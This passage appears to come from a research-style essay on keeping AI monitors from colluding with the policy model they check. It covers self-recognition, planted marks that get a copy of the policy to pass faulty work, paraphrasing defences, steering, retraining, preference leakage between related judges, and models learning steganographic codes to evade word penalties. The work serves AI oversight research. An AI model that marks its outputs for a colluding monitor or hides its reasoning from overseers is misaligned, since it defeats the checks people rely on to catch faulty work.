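That would be very useful for a person who reads the paraphrases, or for a second monitor that doesn't have the code. It wouldn't stop the original monitor from colluding, because the monitor can still act on a hidden "pass this one" after the paraphraser makes it open. A paraphraser for removing marks would need a different reward. For example, training could reward it when the monitor gives a faulty output the same score as an equally faulty output from another model. This would require a collection of outputs with known faults, and the paraphraser might learn to make the faults more obvious instead of removing the mark.

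Training against the gap also requires a task on which the gap appears, and a developer who suspects an unknown mark may not know which task to use.

### What rewriting costs the monitor

When a rewriter changes the style, it can also remove a fault the monitor should catch. It may fix a bug without mentioning it, hide a contradiction between two paragraphs, or leave out the detail that showed a claim was false. The monitor then approves the rewritten text, but the user receives the original, which still has the fault. The rewriter can also introduce errors, as aggressive paraphrasing did in some of Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries, and these errors can cause false alarms.

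Stronger edits are riskier in this respect. A summary removes the most evidence about the author, but it may leave out the line of code with the bug. A developer can run the original and restyled code on the same tests, as Mahbub and Feng did, but those tests may miss a deliberately hidden bug, so matching outputs don't prove that the bug survived the restyling.

A developer can measure how much rewriting hides faults by comparing how many faulty outputs the monitor passes before and after it. Suppose the monitor passes 90% of the policy's faulty outputs and 40% of other models' before rewriting, then 55% and 50% after. The excess leniency has fallen from 50 points to 5, but the monitor misses 10 points more of the other models' faults because rewriting has made faults harder to find. The developer still gains a lot, since the monitor now catches 45% of the policy's faults instead of 10%.

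If the bias were smaller, the same rewriter would make the monitor miss more faults. For example, the monitor might pass 46% of the policy's faulty outputs before rewriting and 51% afterwards, even as the excess fell from 6 points to 1. Several of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested showed a bias this small or none, so a developer should measure the bias before deciding whether to rewrite.

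One way to limit the damage is to have the monitor score both versions in separate conversations and keep the more suspicious score. The monitor can then still catch a fault in the original that the rewriter accidentally fixed. This doubles the monitor's work and adds false alarms, because it has two chances to flag a sound output. Comparing the scores is also useful. If the monitor is consistently more lenient towards the originals of faulty outputs than towards their paraphrases, and a monitor from another family is not, something in the original wording probably affects the first monitor's verdict.

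None of these experiments tested both threats with the same rewriter, so their results can't be compared directly. Armstrong's classifier still identified the right model for 53.1% of paraphrased texts, while Dimgba and Williams's receiver recovered only one of 104 synonym messages. This difference doesn't establish that style survives rewriting better than planted marks do, because the classifier could combine weak evidence from a whole text, whereas the receiver needed every bit of its message. The texts, models and rewriters also differed.

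A direct comparison would start with faulty outputs from one policy, some with a known mark and some without, and add equally faulty outputs from other models. One rewriter would edit all of them at each strength, from replacing words with synonyms to summarising the text. The experimenters would then measure whether the monitor still recognises the policy's unmarked outputs, whether it still responds to the mark, and how many faults an unrelated monitor can still find.

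## Removing either by training or replacing the monitor

A rewriter has to process every output, whereas training changes a model once. But training requires examples of the behaviour to remove, and a developer can get these far more easily for self-recognition than for a planted signal.

To train out self-recognition, the developer gives the same prompts to the policy and to several other models. Labelling the outputs takes almost no work, because the developer knows which model wrote each one. A few hundred examples can be enough, as in the fine-tuning by Panickssery and colleagues. To train out a planted signal, the developer needs outputs labelled as marked or unmarked, and can't label them until it has found the mark.

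A developer who knows the cue can include it in the training examples used to remove the behavior. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained one model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They trained another on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions. To repair the first model, they wrote 1,000 examples that contained the hint but whose answers didn't follow it. The second model had no cue to include, so they used general safety data. That still cut its harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but those answers were easy to see. A developer facing an unknown signal may not see the cue or the faults that the monitor lets through.

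The developer can get around this by training the monitor on outputs in which the policy deliberately introduced a fault, and rewarding it for flagging them whatever mark they carry. Faults that the developer adds afterwards won't work, because the policy hasn't marked them. However, confirmed deliberate faults are rare, and the monitor may learn to spot those particular faults while still responding to the mark elsewhere.

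### Training away the ability or the leniency

A developer can try to stop the monitor from recognising the policy's text, or to stop it from judging that text leniently.

To remove the leniency, training can reward the monitor for giving the same score to equally faulty outputs from the policy and from other models. This may be enough for monitoring, where only the verdict matters. It also works when the leniency has other causes, such as familiar wording. It doesn't help with trusted editing or honeypotting, where the problem is the model's ability to tell its own text from inserted text.

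Self-recognition is harder to train away than a planted signal, partly because it is hard to tell whether the training has worked. A monitor that fails a recognition test after training may have learned only to answer "not mine". *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes models that can pick out their own text from a pair but fail when they see one text at a time. Its method improved the single-text performance of three such models, so a model that fails the test may still have an ability that further work can bring out. A model trained to deny authorship might also still show a drop in entropy on its own text, an effect that grew with model size in *From Simulation to Enaction*.

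### An internal direction for claiming a text

A developer with access to the weights can intervene on self-recognition without retraining the model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "I wrote this". They used 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. They recorded the activations over the last ten tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the model's texts and the human ones. They also subtracted directions linked to answering "yes", "A" or "me".

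Steering means adding this direction to the activations while the model answers. At layers 14 to 16, with the right strength, steering made the model claim to have written essentially every text, whoever the author was. Steering in the opposite direction made it deny having written any text. Removing the direction from the activations made the model claim authorship much less often.

Ackerman and Panickssery also applied the direction only to the text the model was reading, not to its answer. This too strongly affected what the model said about authorship, which suggests that the direction affects how the model processes a text as well as how it replies. On an unrelated yes-or-no task, steering towards "mine" had no effect at layer 16, while strong steering towards "not mine" had a modest one. They think "not mine" overlaps with negation in general.

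However, the direction may not be specific to this model's own writing. It came from comparing the model's text with human text, and when all texts were the same length, the model could barely distinguish its own text from that of other chat models. Removing the direction might therefore make a monitor stop claiming to have written machine-written text in general. A monitor that denies authorship may still be unfair, so a developer would still have to measure its verdicts.

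### Steering a judge away from its own answers

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered the judge's verdicts themselves. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The verdicts fell into three groups: the judge wrongly chose its own summary, rightly chose its own, or rightly chose the other one. A useful intervention reverses the first group and leaves the other two unchanged.

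The team built steering directions in two ways, by averaging differences in activations and by optimising a direction on a few examples. Each method had one version with labels showing the judge which summary was its own, and one without. For comparison, the team also trained the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to agree with the panel. The last column gives the calculated number of correct verdicts if each group contained 100. Without intervention, that number is 200.

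| Intervention | Wrong choices of its own summary reversed | Right choices of its own reversed | Right choices of the other reversed | Right verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |
| Optimised direction, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| Averaged direction, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Averaged direction, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
| Optimised direction, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |

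The 47% and 93% measure the harm done by two different steering directions, not the harm before and after steering. Both averaged directions behave much like a judge that always picks the other summary, which would also correct every biased verdict. In this calculation, only DPO does better than leaving the judge unchanged. That result may overstate DPO's benefit, because the training used all the examples of the three kinds and the judge may have memorised some of them.

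Also, in more than half of the cases behind the headline figure of 97%, steering "corrected" a verdict that people didn't consider wrong. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% in the group where the judge had supposedly shown bias.

A developer who can't access the weights can change the instructions. A prompt that warned Llama about its bias corrected none of the biased verdicts. Making judges compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, cut self-preference by 31.5% on average in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). This is an easy first step, but most of the bias remains.

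### Whether the change lasts

Developers keep training their models, so a reduction in self-recognition has to survive later updates, and it is not yet known whether it would. Panickssery and colleagues and St. Amand and colleagues trained models to claim texts as their own more reliably, not less. Some developers may want to raise recognition for other reasons. One remedy that He and colleagues tried on the model trained on insecure code was to teach it to recognise its own text, though this worked less well than their own method.

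Their cheating model provides the closest evidence on durability because, like a colluding monitor, it gives a wrong answer when the text contains a cue. The table shows how often the hint switched GPT-OSS-20B from the right answer to the planted wrong one. The last two columns each start from the repaired model.

| Repair | Before repair | Right after repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
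|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Reinforcement learning that also starts from half-finished cheating answers | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate after every repair, but the rate stayed well below the 26.1% of the original model, which nobody had taught to cheat. The third method, PEARL, lasted best here because the model had practised recovering from answers that had started to go wrong. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, unrelated training hardly affected the fine-tuning repair (3.9% before, 4.5% after), and that repair held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating.

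Recognition might come back faster than this. It emerges during the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so an ordinary update could act more like the examples of cheating than like unrelated data. A developer should repeat the recognition and leniency tests after every update.

### When a penalty moves the signal

A developer who finds a signal can penalise the policy for using it, but the policy may learn to hide the same information instead, as models did in experiments that Mathew and colleagues first published in 2024.

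In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised certain words in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In multiplication problems, they extended the list of banned strings twice, finally to about 70, and each time the model found a substitute that wasn't on the list.

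In another task, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips and was penalized for naming its sides. It invented its own code and got 98% of the answers right. To check that it was using the code, the researchers wrote the first coded step themselves, regardless of the coin's actual state. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, which showed that the model was still using the same method in different words.

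When Skaf and colleagues penalised the names of characters in stories, a model also began to replace names that had never appeared in its training. But the monitor in all these experiments only matched strings, and a person reading the reasoning could have worked out many of the substitutes. The coin-flip code emerged in only one of three runs.

Later work suggests that models learn some kinds of hiding much more easily than others. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared passing on a hidden message, reasoning in an open but unreadable code, and reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. Qwen3.6-35B, trained by reinforcement learning with an encoding rule in its instructions, learned the open code almost immediately and hidden messages within about a hundred steps. After 760 steps of training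 on hidden reasoning, it encoded only 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model learned hidden reasoning easily in one task, reaching 100% within about twenty steps. The task required trying many combinations of items, which the model could choose almost arbitrarily. Schulz and colleagues point out that real agents' work also involves many arbitrary choices.

These findings are reassuring about hidden reasoning, but less so about planted signals. A policy that marks a faulty output already has the information it needs to convey, so it needs only the easier skill of passing a message. However, the experiments measured what models can learn when training directly rewards hiding. Ordinary training would reward a mark only if the policy gains from the monitor's verdict. It does gain when a developer rewards the policy with scores from a copy of itself, because any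 cue that raises the score also raises the reward.

### Telling removal from concealment

Training against a detector rewards the policy whenever the detector finds nothing. The policy can get that reward by dropping the signal or by switching to one the detector misses, so a detector that finds nothing after training is only weak evidence that the training removed the signal.

A better check is whether the monitor still favours the policy's faulty work. Suppose the results look like this:

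| | Before training | Signal removed | Signal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked outputs that the detector flags | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| The policy's faulty outputs that the monitor passes | 90% | 43% | 88% |
| Other models' equally faulty outputs that it passes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The detector's results are the same in the last two columns, but the monitor's verdicts differ. Any leniency that remains after the signal is gone may come from recognition. The developer can check this by changing who the policy expects to read its work.

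The held-out test should look for the signal by a different method from the one used in training, such as measuring the steganographic gap if training used a text classifier. Activation detectors also work if the training did not use them. New test cases for the same detector are not enough. In the experiment with names, a tester who searched for names absent from the training would have found fewer of those as well, and might have concluded that the removal had generalised when in fact the evasion had.

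The developer also has to keep the held-out test out of training. A developer who runs the training 20 times and keeps the version that does best on the test is selecting for policies that pass it, whether those policies have dropped the signal or hidden it better.

### Replacing the monitor

Replacing the monitor with a different model doesn't require any examples of the signal. An unrelated monitor should prevent most self-recognition and make most shared-key marks ineffective, though focal-point cues may still work. It may also judge correctness differently from the policy, which helps catch honest mistakes that two copies would share.

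But models with different names can still be related, because developers often train one model on another's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how this affects judges. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged these two "students" against each other. For each student, the team compared its win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both judges:

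leakage = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

and averaged the result over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the leakage is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
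| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone choosing a monitor. Judges favoured the student of their student almost as much as their own student, so the preference can pass through an intermediate model. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear safe level. Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so the buyer of a monitor may have no way to check which models' answers it learned from. The low figure in the last row offers little reassurance, because the judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, older and weaker models that may have given noisier verdicts.

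A recognition test would have missed the judges' preference for their students' text. The judges identified that text between 30% and 53% of the time (chance is 50%), while a trained classifier told three students apart with 82.4% accuracy (chance is 33%). The preference doesn't seem to depend on the judge knowing whose text it is reading, so a developer has to test a new monitor for leniency directly.

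Models from different developers can also have similar preferences. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero for both kinds of student they trained. Each judge gave its own student about the same win rate as the other judge gave that student. Perhaps neither judge was biased, or perhaps both favored the same traits, in which case replacing one judge with the other would change little.

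If no unrelated monitor is available, the developer can correct the scores of a related one. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often a related judge wrongly favoured models trained on GPT-4's output than wrongly rejected them. An adjustment based on separate labelled examples cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers instead left it at 18.7. Such an adjustment can correct a general preference, but not a signal that singles out a few outputs.

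### If the new monitor is weaker

The main objection to replacing the monitor is that the best alternative may be worse at finding faults, especially in the work of a developer's newest model.

Whether to replace a monitor that is a copy of the policy depends on how lenient the copy is toward the policy's outputs. Suppose the copy passes 40% of other models' faulty outputs but 90% of the policy's, while a weaker, unrelated monitor passes 60% of both. The unrelated monitor is better here because it catches 40% of the policy's faulty outputs instead of 10%. But if the copy passed only 46% of the policy's faulty outputs, replacing it would let more of them through. A copy that looks only slightly lenient on ordinary faults could still be very lenient on deliberate ones if the policy marks them, so the developer needs to estimate its leniency on both.

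A more capable monitor isn't necessarily fairer. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Greater capability was often unrelated to lower self-preference, and sometimes went with more of it. This matters less for a monitor that never reads its own model's work, but it is a reason not to choose a monitor by its general benchmark scores. It is better to compare how many of the policy's known faults each candidate catches at the same false alarm rate.

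The developer can also keep the copy and add the weaker monitor, sending an output to a person if either one flags it. If the copy misses 90% of the policy's faults and the other monitor misses 60%, both miss 54% when their errors are independent. This is only slightly better than the weaker monitor alone, and the person has to review false alarms from both. With the less lenient copy, which misses 46%, the pair would miss about 28%, much better than either alone. Real monitors tend to miss some of the same difficult faults, so the actual gain would be smaller.
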